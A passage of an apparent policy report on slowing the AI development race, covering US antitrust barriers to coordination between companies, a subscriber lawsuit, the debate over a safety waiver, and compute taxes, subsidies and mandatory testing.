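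In the race model, a company that took the charter seriously would have a lower *e*, because it would value a rival's safe success almost as much as its own. But a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals could conclude that it must win for humanity to benefit. The charter also doesn't reduce the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes for computing over the next year. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

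### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

US law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together, even if each fears losing customers by slowing down alone. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever its purpose. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic may each decide independently to match the other's prices, but they may not agree to do so.

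An agreement to raise prices would be a poor way to slow the race, since it would give the companies more profit to spend on research. An agreement to delay new models would slow it directly. A court might treat an agreement to delay as an illegal limit on output, or it might weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

Companies that agree to limit competition can't rely on safety as a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Courts have some reason to be suspicious of safety arguments, because competitors can also agree to delay safety improvements. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold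 back pollution controls, and they settled the case.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They argue that an agreement to slow progress reduces the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent all US subscribers. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

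The economic argument makes sense, since a subscriber who pays the same $20 for a model that improves more slowly gets less for the money. Proving an agreement will be harder, because public support for a proposal isn't necessarily a commitment to carry it out, and Amodei wrote in his essay that some forms of coordination would need government support. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which would be difficult unless the companies had held back better models.

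Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin this work. Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing a method for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

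The waiver has met strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

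An antitrust exemption for AI has some support in Congress, where senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a bill to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. One answer it suggested was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts weighed whether existing law is enough or regulators should give clearer guidance. The two federal competition agencies are revising their rules on cooperation between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The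 Prompt* (2026), so guidance could come fairly soon. Such guidance would make joint testing less legally risky, but it probably wouldn't protect an agreement to stop releasing models. It also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers.

### A tax on computation

A government could raise all the companies' costs by taxing the computing power they use. The companies wouldn't need to agree on anything, and the government would receive the money instead of them. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, a 10% tax would raise about $3.9 billion a year from that company alone, and the government could spend the money on safety research.

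A tax on computing has an uncertain effect on safety. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, raising the price of computing makes a race between identical companies safer only when *θ* is above *α*/*β*, meaning that performance is outpacing safety. Otherwise the tax does harm, because companies also cut the computing they use for safety. A government could exempt safety work, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. The two can overlap, because the same experiment can make a model both more obedient and more useful.

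A constant tax would also delay progress only once. If the cost of computing falls 30% a year, a 20% tax raises it to its level of about six months earlier, and it then keeps falling at the same rate. Slowing the race for longer would require a tax that kept rising. Even the one-time delay might be small, because companies have already contracted for years of computing and would probably still use chips they had to pay for.

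A tax on all computing would raise the prices of cheap models by the largest percentage. Serving customers costs Anthropic about 15% of revenue, so if Anthropic passed on only the tax on serving, a 10% tax would add about 1.5% to its average price. A company whose serving costs were 80% of its price would have to charge 8% more. Taxing only the computing used for training would avoid this, but training is getting harder to separate from other computing because companies now run finished models to do research.

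Companies could also build their next data centres in a country without the tax. The United States has received most of the world's AI chips since 2022, so an American tax would cover a large share of them at first. But the tax would help Chinese developers compete unless China adopted a similar one.

A government could subsidize computing for one careful company instead of taxing everyone. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely by pushing the company's rivals to neglect safety. The government would have to choose the right company and give it enough help to end serious competition, which would concentrate a great deal of power in that company.

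Amodei's November proposals for legislation are more direct. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If every company must run the same test before a release, none loses customers to a rival that skipped it. Such a law would work whether margins were high or low, as long as companies could pay for the tests and regulators could tell whether companies had run them properly.
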